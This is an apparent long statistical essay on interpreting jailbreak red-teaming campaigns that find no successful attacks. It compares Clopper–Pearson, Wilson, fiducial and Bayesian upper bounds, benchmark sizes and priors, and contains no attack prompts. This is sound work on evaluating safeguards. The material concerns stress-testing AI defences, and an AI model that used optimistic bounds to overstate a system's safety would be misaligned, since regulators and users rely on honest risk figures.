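Bounds also cause problems when people use them in further calculations. *The First Positive* considers a medical test that gave no false positives in 13,000 trials. The chance that a person who tests positive has the condition is 1.7% if the false-positive rate is at its upper limit and 100% if it is at its lower limit, zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using 95% bounds to be conservative may backfire in a later decision.

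*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the related point that combining several bounds compounds their pessimism. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 failed attempts in each of ten fields of misuse and wants to bound the sum of the ten success rates. Adding the ten separate bounds gives 3.0%. Analysing all 10,000 failed attempts together gives a valid 95% bound of 0.30% on the same sum, because if the sum were higher, the chance of at least one success would exceed 95%.

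### Why the bound cannot go below 3/n

A campaign of 1,000 attempts cannot produce a 95% upper bound below 0.2991%, which is the bound when no attempt succeeds. If the true rate is lower than that, such as 0.05% or one in a million, every possible bound lies above it. Coverage is then 100%, and the bound gives very little information about how good the safeguards are.

Any rule that keeps the 95% guarantee must give an upper bound of at least 0.2991% when no attack succeeds, unless it adds a random draw to the data. Suppose a rule gave 0.25% after a clean campaign. If the true rate were 0.26%, 7.4% of campaigns would be clean, and the rule would be wrong in all of them, which is more than the 5% the guarantee allows. Adding a random draw would permit a smaller bound, but few readers would accept a safety figure that depended partly on that draw.

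For true rates above 0.30%, coverage moves up and down. Just above 0.30% it is 95%, because only a clean campaign gives a bound that is too low. As the true rate rises, clean campaigns become rarer and coverage climbs to 99.1%. It drops back to 95% at 0.47%, where a campaign with one success also starts to give a bound that is too low.

Statisticians disagree about whether this excess coverage is worth having. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes the choice between exact and approximate methods as a trade-off and notes that some regulators insist on exact intervals because their coverage can't fall below the stated level.

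### The Wilson bound and other approximations

The approximation in most textbooks is useless for a campaign with no successful jailbreaks. It gives the interval p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ = k/n is the observed share and z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. When k is zero, p̂ is also zero and the interval runs from zero to zero.

Even when there are some successes, the 95% Wald interval's coverage can be far below 95% at the rates that matter here. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that at a true rate of 0.5%, its coverage is 94.5% with 591 trials but 79.2% with 592. At 592 trials, the interval for a single success ends just short of 0.5%, so it misses the true rate in every campaign with one success.

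Student's t-intervals and bootstrap intervals fail in the same way. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven open models on 250 prompts each and computed t-intervals from the results, which included some successes for every model. On four of the models, however, none of the 50 direct requests succeeded, and for those requests the same formula would give an interval of zero width. The exact upper bound is 5.8%. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because resampling data that are all zeros gives only zeros. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, warns that an interval that has shrunk to a point in this way is not evidence of zero uncertainty.

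Many recent jailbreak papers use the Wilson score interval instead. *The Great Pretender* (2026) prefers it because it still works when the success rate is close to zero, as it will be for a near-perfect defence. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, give much the same reason. The Wilson method calculates the standard error at the candidate rate p instead of the observed share, so its limits are the solutions of the equation that *Cortex* gives:

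(p̂ − p)² = z² × p(1 − p)/n.

With p̂ = 0, the Wilson upper limit is z²/(n + z²). A one-sided 95% bound uses z = 1.645, which gives 0.27% for the invented campaign. This is below the exact bound of 0.2991%, so the Wilson bound doesn't guarantee 95% coverage. The table below compares the coverage of the two one-sided bounds for campaigns of 1,000 attempts.

| True rate | Clopper–Pearson coverage | Wilson coverage |
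|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.28% | 100% | 93.9% |
| 0.40% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| 0.46% | 99.0% | 94.4% |

At these low rates the shortfall is small, and the worst coverage is 93.3%, just above a true rate of 0.27%.

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for samples of 40 or fewer and the Agresti–Coull interval, a simplified variant, for larger ones. But they evaluated two-sided intervals, and they wanted short intervals with coverage close to 95% rather than at least 95%. They caution that one-sided intervals behave differently.

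They also found that the Wilson interval's coverage drops sharply when the true rate is very close to zero. With 1,000 attempts and a true rate of 0.017%, the two-sided interval covers the truth only 84% of the time, because its lower limit rises above 0.017% as soon as one attempt succeeds. Its upper limit stays above the true rate at these rates. After a campaign with no successes, the upper limit is 0.38%, which is higher than the exact one-sided bound.

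The Clopper–Pearson bound seems the better choice for a safety claim. It is 0.03 percentage points higher after a clean campaign, but it lets the report state "at least 95%" without qualification, provided that the binomial model holds.

### Planning the number of attempts

Clopper and Pearson published charts for planning the size of a sample as well as for reading off limits. For a clean campaign, the zero-success formula does the job. To get a 95% upper bound no higher than a target rate p, the organisers need

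n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

attempts, all of them failures. The last column of the table gives the number they need if one attempt succeeds.

| Target for the upper bound | Attempts needed with no success | Attempts needed with one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

Each tenfold reduction in the target takes about ten times as many attempts. At 20 attempts per tester, a target of 0.01% would need about 1,500 testers.

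These numbers of attempts suffice if no jailbreak succeeds, so the organisers should also work out how likely that is. Suppose they plan 2,995 attempts to show that the rate is below 0.1%. If the true rate is 0.05%, the model meets the target, but the chance of seeing no successful jailbreaks is only 22%. At a true rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%. For a 90% chance, the true rate has to be about 0.0035%, roughly a twenty-eighth of the target.

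A larger campaign of about 4,740 attempts can meet the 0.1% target even with one success. If the true rate is 0.01%, there is a 92% chance of at most one success. Neyman complained in 1977 that many researchers neglect this part of planning and run experiments with little chance of detecting what they are looking for.

### Which rates a clean benchmark can test

Kaur applies the same arithmetic to public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. The percentages below are what Kaur calls false-certification probabilities, the chances that a model with a given rate of harmful output produces none.

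| True rate | 250 prompts | 520 | 2,100 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 60.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The eight benchmarks that Kaur reviewed have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. If the true jailbreak rate is 1%, seven of them are large enough to keep the probability of observing no jailbreaks below 5%. None is large enough if the rate is 0.1%. At that rate, a test using AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would more likely than not produce no jailbreaks.

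Kaur's main argument uses the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. Compare a model whose rate is p with one whose rate is half that. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the worse model by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

For the invented campaign and p = 1%, this is 0.0065, so the clean result is strong evidence for the better model. For p = 0.1% it is 0.61, and for p = 0.01% it is 0.95, which leaves the odds almost unchanged. To cut the odds by a factor of ten, a tester would need 458 clean prompts at 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%.

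A given budget therefore sets a minimum rate, below which a clean result can't shift the odds by the required factor. For a tenfold shift with 1,000 attempts, the minimum is about 0.46%. Even a clean result on 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds for rates below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that for such rare harms developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks of this kind and rely on other evidence.

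The required shift depends on the stakes. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator starts with even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator should ask for a hundredfold shift, which takes 915 clean prompts at a rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

The same formula applies if one of the 1,000 attempts succeeds. The odds on a rate of 0.1% against 0.05% then rise by a factor of only 1.2, whereas no successes would have cut them by a factor of 1.6. One success can even be strong evidence for the lower of two rates, as it is when comparing 1% with 0.5%, because a model with a rate of 1% should have produced about ten.

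The exact minimum number of prompts depends on the comparison with a model with half the jailbreak rate, which Kaur chose because safety reports often claim improvements of about that size. Distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from practically zero takes only about half as many prompts. The upper confidence bound needs no such comparison and is valid for a campaign of any size, though it may be too high to be useful for a small one.

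Both the table and the minimum rates assume approximately independent trials. Benchmarks often contain many prompts written from a few templates, and a model that refuses one prompt tends to refuse others from the same template. Kaur notes that this raises the chance of a clean result at any given rate, so the actual false-certification probabilities are higher than those in the table.

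## The fiducial statement and what it adds

Neyman's guarantee does not give the probability that this particular model's jailbreak rate is below 0.30%. Ronald Fisher thought he could derive such a probability from the data without a prior. His argument works smoothly for measurements but not for counts. After a campaign with no successes, it can give an upper bound of 0.30% or 0.23%, depending on a choice that the data don't determine.

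### Solving for the unknown

Suppose a kitchen scale makes random errors, normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 gram. The reading X is the true weight μ plus an error Z:

X = μ + Z.

The scale shows 10 grams. The error took some particular value z, so μ = 10 − z, but nobody knows z. Fisher's step is to go on treating the error as a random draw from its original distribution, even though the weighing is over. Then

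μ = 10 − Z,

so μ now has a normal distribution centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and lies below 11.64 with probability 95%. This switch from the unknown z to the random Z is the whole of the fiducial argument, according to Hannig (2009), in *On Generalized Fiducial Inference*.

Neyman's 95% upper bound for the weight is also 11.64 grams, but Fisher's version rests on an extra assumption. Dawid (2020) explains in *Fiducial inference then and now* that both approaches take the error to be independent of the true weight, and Fisher also takes it to be independent of the reading. Someone who knows that the object is a nine-gram coin would reject Fisher's extra assumption, because they could work out from a reading of 10 grams that the error was +1 gram. The assumption is plausible only for someone who knows nothing about the weight in advance.

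Fisher first published the argument in 1930, in a general form. Let F(t; θ) be the probability that a statistic is at most t when the parameter is θ. If F falls steadily from 1 to 0 as θ rises, then 1 − F(t; θ) rises from 0 to 1, as a distribution function for θ would, and Fisher used it as one. In his example, a sample of four pairs has a correlation of 0.99, and the true correlation has a 5% fiducial probability of being below 0.765. Fisher explained the 5% as the share of samples in which the true correlation is below the limit calculated this way. Zabell (1992) concludes in *R. A. Fisher and the Fiducial Argument* that this early version was virtually the same as Neyman's later theory.

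Fisher (1935), in *The Fiducial Argument in Statistical Inference*, applied the fiducial argument to the mean of a normal population and stated two restrictions. The statistic has to use all the relevant information in the sample, and its sampling distribution "must be continuous". Fisher named the binomial as a distribution that isn't continuous. A count of successful jailbreaks is binomial, so the argument in its original form doesn't apply to it.

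### Why a count gives a range of rates

To extend the argument to counts, Hannig writes the binomial model in the same form as the model of the scale. Each attempt gets a random number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and succeeds if U is below p, which happens with probability p. These random numbers correspond to the scale's error.

With the count fixed, we can solve for p. If k attempts succeeded, exactly k of the random numbers are below p, so p lies between the kth smallest and the (k + 1)th smallest. Every rate in that gap would have produced the same count. Each set of random numbers therefore gives a range of rates, unlike the scale example, where each possible error gives a single weight.

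The upper end of the range, the (k + 1)th smallest number, follows Beta(k + 1, n − k), as in the calculation of the Clopper–Pearson bound. By the same reasoning, the lower end, the kth smallest, follows Beta(k, n − k + 1). These are the two limiting fiducial distributions for a binomial rate, which come from always taking the upper end or always taking the lower end.

In the invented campaign k is zero, so p lies between zero and the smallest of 1,000 uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. That smallest number has a Beta(1, 1000) distribution, which averages about 0.1% and exceeds 0.2991% with probability 5%. Using the top of the range for p therefore gives a 95% upper bound of 0.30%, the same as Clopper–Pearson. Using the bottom puts all the probability on zero, but 1,000 failed attempts do not prove that nobody can jailbreak the model.

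### Picking a rate from the range

One option is to leave the range as it is. In 63% of draws, the smallest random number is below 0.1%, so the whole range supports the statement that the rate is below 0.1%. In the other 37%, the range extends past 0.1% and leaves the statement undecided. No draw contradicts it, because the range always starts at zero. Arthur Dempster developed this approach in the 1960s. Hannig considers it an honest way to report what remains undecided, but prefers a single distribution because most practitioners find it easier to interpret.

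W. L. Stevens proposed another answer in 1950, following a suggestion of Fisher's. The statistician draws one more random number V between 0 and 1 and replaces the Clopper–Pearson sum, P(K ≤ k), with

P(K < k) + V × P(K = k).

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this equals 5%, so for the invented campaign it solves V × (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05. A draw of V = 1 gives 0.30%, V = 0.5 gives 0.23%, and V = 0.1 gives 0.07%. If V is below 0.05, the bound is zero, which happens after one clean campaign in twenty. Drawing V at random makes coverage exactly 95% at every rate above zero. *On split sample and randomized confidence intervals for binomial proportions* (2014) notes that Stevens's interval completely removes the up-and-down movement in coverage. However, organisers who disliked their V could draw again without disclosing it.

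Generalized fiducial inference, the modern revival that Hannig helped to start, allows any rule for choosing a point from the range. For a binomial rate, Hannig recommends choosing each endpoint with probability 1/2. This produces the "half-corrected" distribution, an equal mixture of the two Beta distributions. *Confidence Distribution and Distribution Estimation for Modern Statistical Inference* (Cui and Xie, 2021) lists it, treating Beta(0, n + 1) as a point mass at zero.

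After a clean campaign, the half-corrected probability that the rate exceeds p is ½ × (1 − p)^1000. Setting this to 5% gives (1 − p)^1000 = 10%, so the 95% upper bound is 0.23%. This equals Stevens's bound with V fixed at one half and the ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound for 90% confidence.

| Successes in 1,000 attempts | 95% bound from Beta(k, n − k + 1) | Half-corrected | From Beta(k + 1, n − k) |
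|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.23% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.30% | 0.41% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.47% | 0.57% | 0.63% |

The reduction from 0.30% to 0.23% comes entirely from the rule for choosing a point. The half-corrected distribution puts 50% of its probability on a rate of exactly zero. Nothing in the campaign supports that 50%, which would be the same after a single failed attempt.

The smaller upper bound also has lower coverage. If the true rate is 0.25%, 8.2% of campaigns find no jailbreak and yield a bound of 0.23%, so coverage is 91.8%. For true rates just above 0.23%, coverage falls to 90%. Hannig chose the half-and-half rule because it did well in simulations, and shows that the choice matters less as the sample grows. But that result helps little when a campaign finds no jailbreaks, because the bounds after n attempts are then about 2.3/n and 3.0/n, and the half-corrected one is 23% lower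 however many attempts the testers make.

### How Fisher and Neyman parted

In 1934 statisticians could still use "confidence limits" and "fiducial limits" interchangeably. Clopper and Pearson wrote "confidence or fiducial limits" in their title and defined both by how often the limits are correct in repeated samples. The older term, "fiducial limits," still appears in quality control, where *A Note On the Use of Fiducial Limits for Control Charts* (Lee and Park, 2012) uses it for the Clopper–Pearson formulas.

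Neyman introduced confidence intervals to the Royal Statistical Society in June 1934 as an alternative description and development of Fisher's theory. Fisher was among the few who commented favourably. According to Zabell, he called the generalisation "wide and very handsome" but thought Neyman had given up a lot to achieve it. Neyman didn't require intervals to use all the information in the sample, so two valid intervals from the same data could conflict. For counts, Neyman's method also replaced exact probabilities with inequalities, such as the "at least 95%" of the Clopper–Pearson bound.

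Relations broke down within a year. In the 1935 paper Fisher complained that Neyman's proofs justified many statements that were "mutually inconsistent".

Fisher and Neyman mainly disagreed about whether the 95% probability still applies once the limits have been calculated. Both accepted that, before the data arrive, the limits have a 95% chance of enclosing the true value. The calculated limits might be, for example, 92.99 and 93.01. Fisher (1955) argued that anyone who accepts the general statement must also accept it with these numbers filled in, and that Neyman's refusal to do so violated deductive logic. Neyman replied to this paper in 1956.

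Fisher's appeal to logic fails as it stands. A die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six, but once it has landed on two, we can't substitute that result and say that two has a one-in-six chance of being six. Substituting observed numbers into a probability statement is valid only if they carry no information about whether this particular statement is true.

Fisher tried to supply this missing condition in a 1956 book. He argued that a probability applies to a particular case if the case belongs to a stated set and nobody can recognise a subset in which the probability differs. For example, a 30% chance of rain for the whole year doesn't apply to a day in January if January is wetter. Fisher claimed that there could be no such subset if the statistic used all the information and the statistician had no prior knowledge. Buehler worked out a theory of these "relevant subsets" in 1959, and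 in 1963 Buehler and Feddersen found one for the t-distribution, which Fisher had used as an illustration. Zabell regards this as a decisive refutation.

### Can it be used as a probability?

Dennis Lindley raised a different problem in 1958. As Dawid summarises the result, a fiducial distribution for a continuous statistic agrees with a Bayesian posterior only if the statistic and parameter can be transformed so that the statistic equals the parameter plus noise, with a uniform prior on the transformed parameter. If no such transformation exists, no prior gives the fiducial distribution.

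For a count, the answer depends on which fiducial distribution one uses. Dividing the density of Beta(k + 1, n − k) by the binomial likelihood leaves 1/(1 − p), so this distribution is the posterior from a prior of that shape, which is almost flat at low rates. The same division for Beta(k, n − k + 1) leaves 1/p. With at least one success, the half-corrected mixture would need a prior proportional to

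k/p + (n − k)/(1 − p),

and this changes with the number of successes. A prior describes what somebody believed before the campaign, so it can't depend on the campaign's result.

Because of this, the bound can depend on whether the evidence is analysed in stages or all at once. Suppose the organisers compute the half-corrected distribution after 500 failed attempts, then update it with Bayes's rule after another 500. The first stage puts 50% of the probability on a rate of zero. The second raises this to 67%, because 500 more failures are certain if the rate is zero. The resulting 95% bound is 0.19%. If the organisers had analysed all 1,000 attempts together, the bound would have been 0.23%. Beta(k + 1, n − k) gives 0.30% either way.

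The fiducial argument has more serious problems when there are several unknowns. Fisher treated a joint fiducial distribution as an ordinary probability distribution, which could be used to compute the distribution of a sum or a difference. Maurice Bartlett objected in 1939 that only analogy justified this. In one of Dawid's examples, there are 50 unknown means, each measured once, and the aim is to estimate the sum of their squares. The joint fiducial distribution gives a 95% interval from 109 to 196. Applying Fisher's argument directly to the sum of the squared measurements gives an interval from 21 to 89, which doesn't overlap with the first.

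Red-teamers would have this problem if they added up rates. Suppose a developer has 1,000 failed attempts in each of ten fields of misuse. Treating the ten Beta(1, 1000) distributions as independent probability distributions and adding random draws from them gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.6% on the sum of the rates, while the direct calculation on all 10,000 attempts gave 0.30%. This error is cautious, but in Dawid's example the joint distribution is badly wrong.

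Hannig concedes much in replying to these objections. In the 2009 paper, he doesn't attempt a theory free of paradoxes, which he considers impossible, and he accepts that the choice of a point in the range is subjective for discrete data. He treats the fiducial argument as a way to invent statistical procedures, and judges them by their coverage and interval length in repeated sampling.

The methods often do well by that test. *Introduction to Generalized Fiducial Inference* (Murph, Hannig and Williams, 2023) reports a simulation of 1,000 data sets, each with 100 observations from a four-dimensional normal distribution. Murph, Hannig and Williams constructed 95% fiducial regions for the distribution's covariance matrix in seven ways, and coverage ranged from 94.6% to 95.9%. They call such intervals "approximate", mainly because the coverage need not be exact.

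In *Generalized Fiducial Inference for Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Count Data*, Thomas and Hannig (2026) analysed how professional footballers divide their time among 100 kinds of movement. Their model has 500 parameters, so it is a real advantage that the fiducial method does not need a prior for each one. In simulations, coverage was close to the stated level and the results agreed with a Bayesian analysis that used flat priors. But the counts in their data range from under a hundred to several thousand, so the study gives little guidance for a count of zero.

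If methods are judged by coverage, Clopper–Pearson is better than the half-corrected bound after a clean campaign, just as it is better than the Wilson bound, because its coverage never falls below 95%. Coverage also cannot justify Fisher's original claim to provide a probability for this model's rate.

### Confidence distributions

Some statisticians use Fisher's curve without claiming that it gives probabilities for the parameter, and call it a confidence distribution. Cui and Xie define it by two conditions. For any given data, it must be a distribution function over the possible values of the parameter. Over repeated samples, its value at the true parameter must be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The second condition guarantees coverage at every confidence level. For example, the value at the true parameter exceeds 0.95 in 5% of samples, and these are the samples in which the 95%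 upper bound is below the true parameter.

*Can't Take the Fiducial Out of Fisher* (2016) quotes a similar account by the statistician David Cox. In Cox's account, each level has a limit from a series of statements that are true at the stated rate in the long run, and the limits at all levels together make up the distribution. Cui and Xie compare the fiducial argument to maximum likelihood, a standard method that often produces a good estimator but does not define what one is.

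A curve built from counts can't meet the second condition exactly, because counts are whole numbers. Cui and Xie therefore use two curves. Upper bounds from the first cover the true value at least as often as stated, and those from the second cover it at most that often. For a binomial rate, the curves are the distribution functions of Beta(k + 1, n − k) and Beta(k, n − k + 1), respectively.

Under this interpretation, the 37% "probability" that the rate exceeds 0.1% is a p-value. If the rate were 0.1% or more, the chance of a clean campaign would be at most 37%.

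Confidence distributions can also be used to combine studies, though for clean campaigns it is simpler to add up the attempts. Suppose two organisations each make 500 failed attempts on the same system, drawn from the same source. Combining their two curves with Fisher's method for p-values gives a 95% upper bound of 0.47%, while adding up the attempts gives 0.30%. Organisations that publish curves should therefore publish the counts as well.

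### What a red-team report can take from it

A fiducial or confidence distribution lets a report give upper bounds at every level, so readers don't have to accept the organisers' choice of 95%. The bounds for the invented campaign are as follows.

| Level | From Beta(1, 1000) | Half-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.07% | 0% |
| 80% | 0.16% | 0.09% |
| 90% | 0.23% | 0.16% |
| 95% | 0.30% | 0.23% |
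| 99% | 0.46% | 0.39% |
| 99.9% | 0.69% | 0.62% |

Neither column required choosing a prior, although the second depends on the half-and-half rule. The Beta(1, 1000) column is the better one to publish because each of its bounds has at least the stated coverage. A regulator who wants 99% confidence can read off 0.46%. The guarantee applies only to a level fixed in advance. A developer who needs a bound below 0.1% can search the curve and find one at 63%, but choosing the level this way does not give 63% coverage.

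The curve also doesn't establish how much harm a developer should expect. Suppose users will make a million further attempts of the same kind as the testers'. The average rate under Beta(1, 1000) is about 0.1%, which would mean roughly 1,000 successful jailbreaks. The half-corrected distribution gives about 500, and the distribution that takes the bottom of the range gives none. The campaign provides no basis for choosing between these forecasts, because all three distributions come from the same 1,000 failed attempts and differ only in which point in the range they use.

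By 1956 Fisher had made the absence of prior knowledge a condition of the fiducial argument. Red-teamers rarely meet this condition, because they usually know how earlier versions of the model fared, and they may know that the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every system it tested up to December 2025. That record is a reason to doubt that a campaign with no successful jailbreaks leaves only a 5% chance of a rate above 0.30%, but the fiducial calculation has no way to include it.

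## The Bayesian statement and its dependence on the prior

A Bayesian can include the record of earlier jailbreaks in the prior, while the fiducial calculation has to leave it out. The drawback is that the bound then depends on the prior, especially after a campaign with no successes. With different priors, the same 1,000 failed attempts can give a 95% bound of 0.30%, 0.19% or zero.

### From prior to posterior

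Bayes's rule multiplies the prior density at each rate by the probability of the campaign's result at that rate, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. For k successes in n attempts, the part of that probability that varies with p is p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). The calculation is easiest if the prior is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1),

where a and b are positive numbers that set its shape. Multiplying the two expressions adds their exponents, so a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a

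Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

posterior. Successes raise the first number and failures raise the second. The 95% credible bound is the rate below which 95% of the posterior lies.

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), has the same density at every rate from 0 to 100%. After the invented campaign, the posterior is Beta(1, 1001) and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/1001), or 0.2988%. The Clopper–Pearson bound, 0.2991%, comes from Beta(1, 1000), so using the uniform prior lowers the bound by as much as one more failed attempt would.

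Hardly anyone holds the beliefs this prior describes, even though it looks neutral. Before the campaign, it assigns a 50% probability to a jailbreak rate above 50% and a 99.7% probability to a rate above 0.30%.

Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule for choosing priors that gives the same answer whether we work with p or a transformation of it, such as its square root. For a binomial rate, the rule gives Beta(½, ½), whose density rises steeply near 0 and 100%. This prior puts 2% of its probability on rates below 0.1%, compared with 0.1% for the uniform prior. The posterior is Beta(0.5, 1000.5), and the 95% upper bound is 0.19%.

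A third prior allows for the possibility that nobody in the stated source of attempts can jailbreak the model. It puts half its weight on a rate of exactly zero and spreads the other half evenly from 0 to 100%. If the rate is zero, a clean campaign is certain. If it isn't, the average chance of a clean campaign under the even spread is 1/1001. The posterior probability of a zero rate is therefore

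0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/1001) = 1001/1002,

or 99.9%, and the 95% bound is zero.

Putting less than half of the prior on a rate of zero barely helps. Any weight above 1.9% leaves more than 95% of the posterior there, so the bound is still zero. This happens because the even spread over the other rates is so implausible. It gives a model that can be jailbroken at all a 50% chance of a rate above 50%, which 1,000 failed attempts refute. The probability lost by those high rates moves to a rate of zero. The result is quite different if we spread the rest of the prior over rates from 0 to 1% instead.

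| Prior weight on zero | Rest spread evenly over | Posterior weight on zero | 95% credible bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 to 100% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 50% | 0 to 1% | 91% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 0 to 100% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 10% | 0 to 1% | 53% | 0.22% |

The prior's influence on a zero-success bound depends on the range of rates being considered. A clean campaign is so unlikely at rates above 0.30% that observing one makes those rates implausible, unless the prior put nearly all its probability on them. Below 0.01%, nearly every campaign is clean, so the posterior there has almost the same shape as the prior, and any claim about rates that low comes from the prior.

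A longer campaign with no successful jailbreaks moves this region down but does not remove it. After n failed attempts, the uniform prior gives an upper bound of about 3.0/n and the Jeffreys prior gives about 1.9/n, so the Jeffreys bound is 36% lower whether the testers make 1,000 attempts or a million.

### One number with three meanings

The table gives 95% upper bounds for 1,000 attempts under all three approaches. The fiducial column uses Beta(k + 1, n − k) because the half-corrected version, which gives a bound of 0.23% for a campaign with no successful jailbreaks, has less than 95% coverage.

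| Successes | Neyman (Clopper–Pearson) | Fiducial | Bayesian, uniform prior | Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | Bayesian, half on zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.19% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.47% | 0.47% | 0.47% | 0.39% | 0.47% |
| 3 | 0.77% | 0.77% | 0.77% | 0.70% | 0.77% |

A single success rules out a rate of zero, so the bound in the last column rises from zero to 0.47%. By the third success, the bounds are within a tenth of each other.

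The first three columns agree because all three bounds come from the curve (1 − p)^1000, the chance of a clean campaign when the jailbreak rate is p. Neyman's bound is the rate at which the curve has fallen to 5% of its height at zero. Under the uniform prior, the Bayesian bound is the rate beyond which 5% of the area under the curve remains. These two bounds are nearly equal because the curve is practically exponential at low rates, and the height of a falling exponential curve is proportional to the area to its right. The fiducial bound uses the same height as Neyman's, interpreted as the chance that the smallest of 1,000 uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 exceeds p.

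But the 5% is a share of repeated campaigns in Neyman's approach, a share of the possible sets of random numbers in the fiducial argument, and a share of one reader's belief in the Bayesian approach.

Suppose we now learn that last month's version of the model had a jailbreak rate of 2%. Neyman's bound stays at 0.30%, because its guarantee does not depend on prior knowledge. The fiducial argument no longer applies, since Fisher required the absence of such knowledge. The Bayesian has to change the prior, and the bound will probably rise.

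A credible bound doesn't have Neyman's guarantee either, unless the prior produces it. At a true rate of 0.2%, 13.5% of campaigns find nothing, and the Jeffreys bound is then too low, so its coverage is 86.5%. With half the prior on zero and a true rate of 0.01%, 90% of campaigns find nothing, and all of these give a bound of zero, which is too low. A Bayesian can answer that the 95% was only meant to hold on average over rates drawn from the prior, which is fair if the prior describes the tested models well.

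### Predicting the next attempts

A developer may care less about p than about whether anyone will succeed in the next 10,000 attempts. A posterior gives this probability directly. At a known rate p, the chance that m further attempts all fail is (1 − p)^m. Averaging this over the posterior from a uniform prior and n failures gives

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

For n = 1,000 and m = 1 the formula gives 1001/1002, so the next attempt succeeds with a probability of about 0.1%. For m = 10,000 it gives 1001/11001, so the probability that none of the next 10,000 attempts succeeds is 9%. Neyman's methods can also produce limits for a future count, but their guarantee is about repeated pairs of campaigns and does not give a probability for this one.

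Putting a single rate into (1 − p)^m would be a mistake. At the average posterior rate of 0.1%, the probability that all 10,000 attempts fail is about 1 in 20,000, far below 9%. Most of the 9% comes from the possibility that the rate is much lower than 0.1%, which is lost when only the average is used.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, derived the equivalent formula for software that runs continuously. After a failure-free run of any length, an observer who began in ignorance should give even odds that the software will last as long again. The usual requirement for critical aircraft systems was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Establishing a median time to failure of a billion hours from testing alone would require running the software for a billion hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini also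 note that an observer who wants a median of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing must believe in roughly a million hours before testing begins.

| Prior | No success in the next 1,000 | No success in the next 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 9% |
| Jeffreys | 71% | 30% |
| Half on zero, rest uniform | 99.95% | 99.91% |

The predictions differ across priors even more than the bounds do. This is awkward because prediction is the main thing the Bayesian approach offers here. After 1,000 failed attempts, the probability that another 10,000 will all fail depends mostly on how much posterior probability lies on rates below about 0.01%, where the campaign provided almost no evidence.

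### Where an honest prior could come from

Earlier campaigns on similar safeguards are the obvious source of prior information. Suppose testers had 5 successes in 1,000 attempts against the previous version of the invented model, and the developer then patched the jailbreaks they found. If the old attempts count as much as the new ones, a reader who began with a uniform prior has 5 successes in 2,000 attempts and a bound of 0.52%. If each old attempt counts as a tenth of a new one, the bound is 0.35%. Ignoring the old campaign returns the bound to 0.30%.

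The counts do not determine the right weight. Littlewood and Strigini point out that such arguments can go wrong because the past products are only a sample and because the new product may not belong to the same population. They found no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Even if we ignore this problem, a good record supports only modest claims. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began in ignorance should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time, which is 92% after ten successes.

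The formula also applies to failures. If testers had broken each of a developer's last ten sets of safeguards, it would give a 92% chance that they can break the eleventh, and therefore at most an 8% chance that the eleventh has a jailbreak rate of zero.

The old version's record may not give a cautious prior for the new version, even if the developer is sure that patching has only improved the safeguards. Suppose the old version's rate was equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, and patching left the 0.01% unchanged but reduced the 1% to 0.2%. The correct prior for the new version then gives equal weight to 0.01% and 0.2%. After 1,000 failed attempts on the new version, the old prior practically rules out its higher rate, because a 1% rate would almost always have produced at least one success. The correct prior still gives a 13% probability to 0.2%. The posterior mean rate is 0.010% under the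 old prior and 0.035% under the correct one, so the old prior understates it by a factor of more than three.

Expert judgement is the other possible source of a prior. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) argue in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Experts in critical software see few products, and they never learn the true failure rate of the reliable ones. Red-teamers are in much the same position with well-defended models. An expert's argument can also be wrong, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) illustrate in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* with the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima.

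### Taking the worst prior

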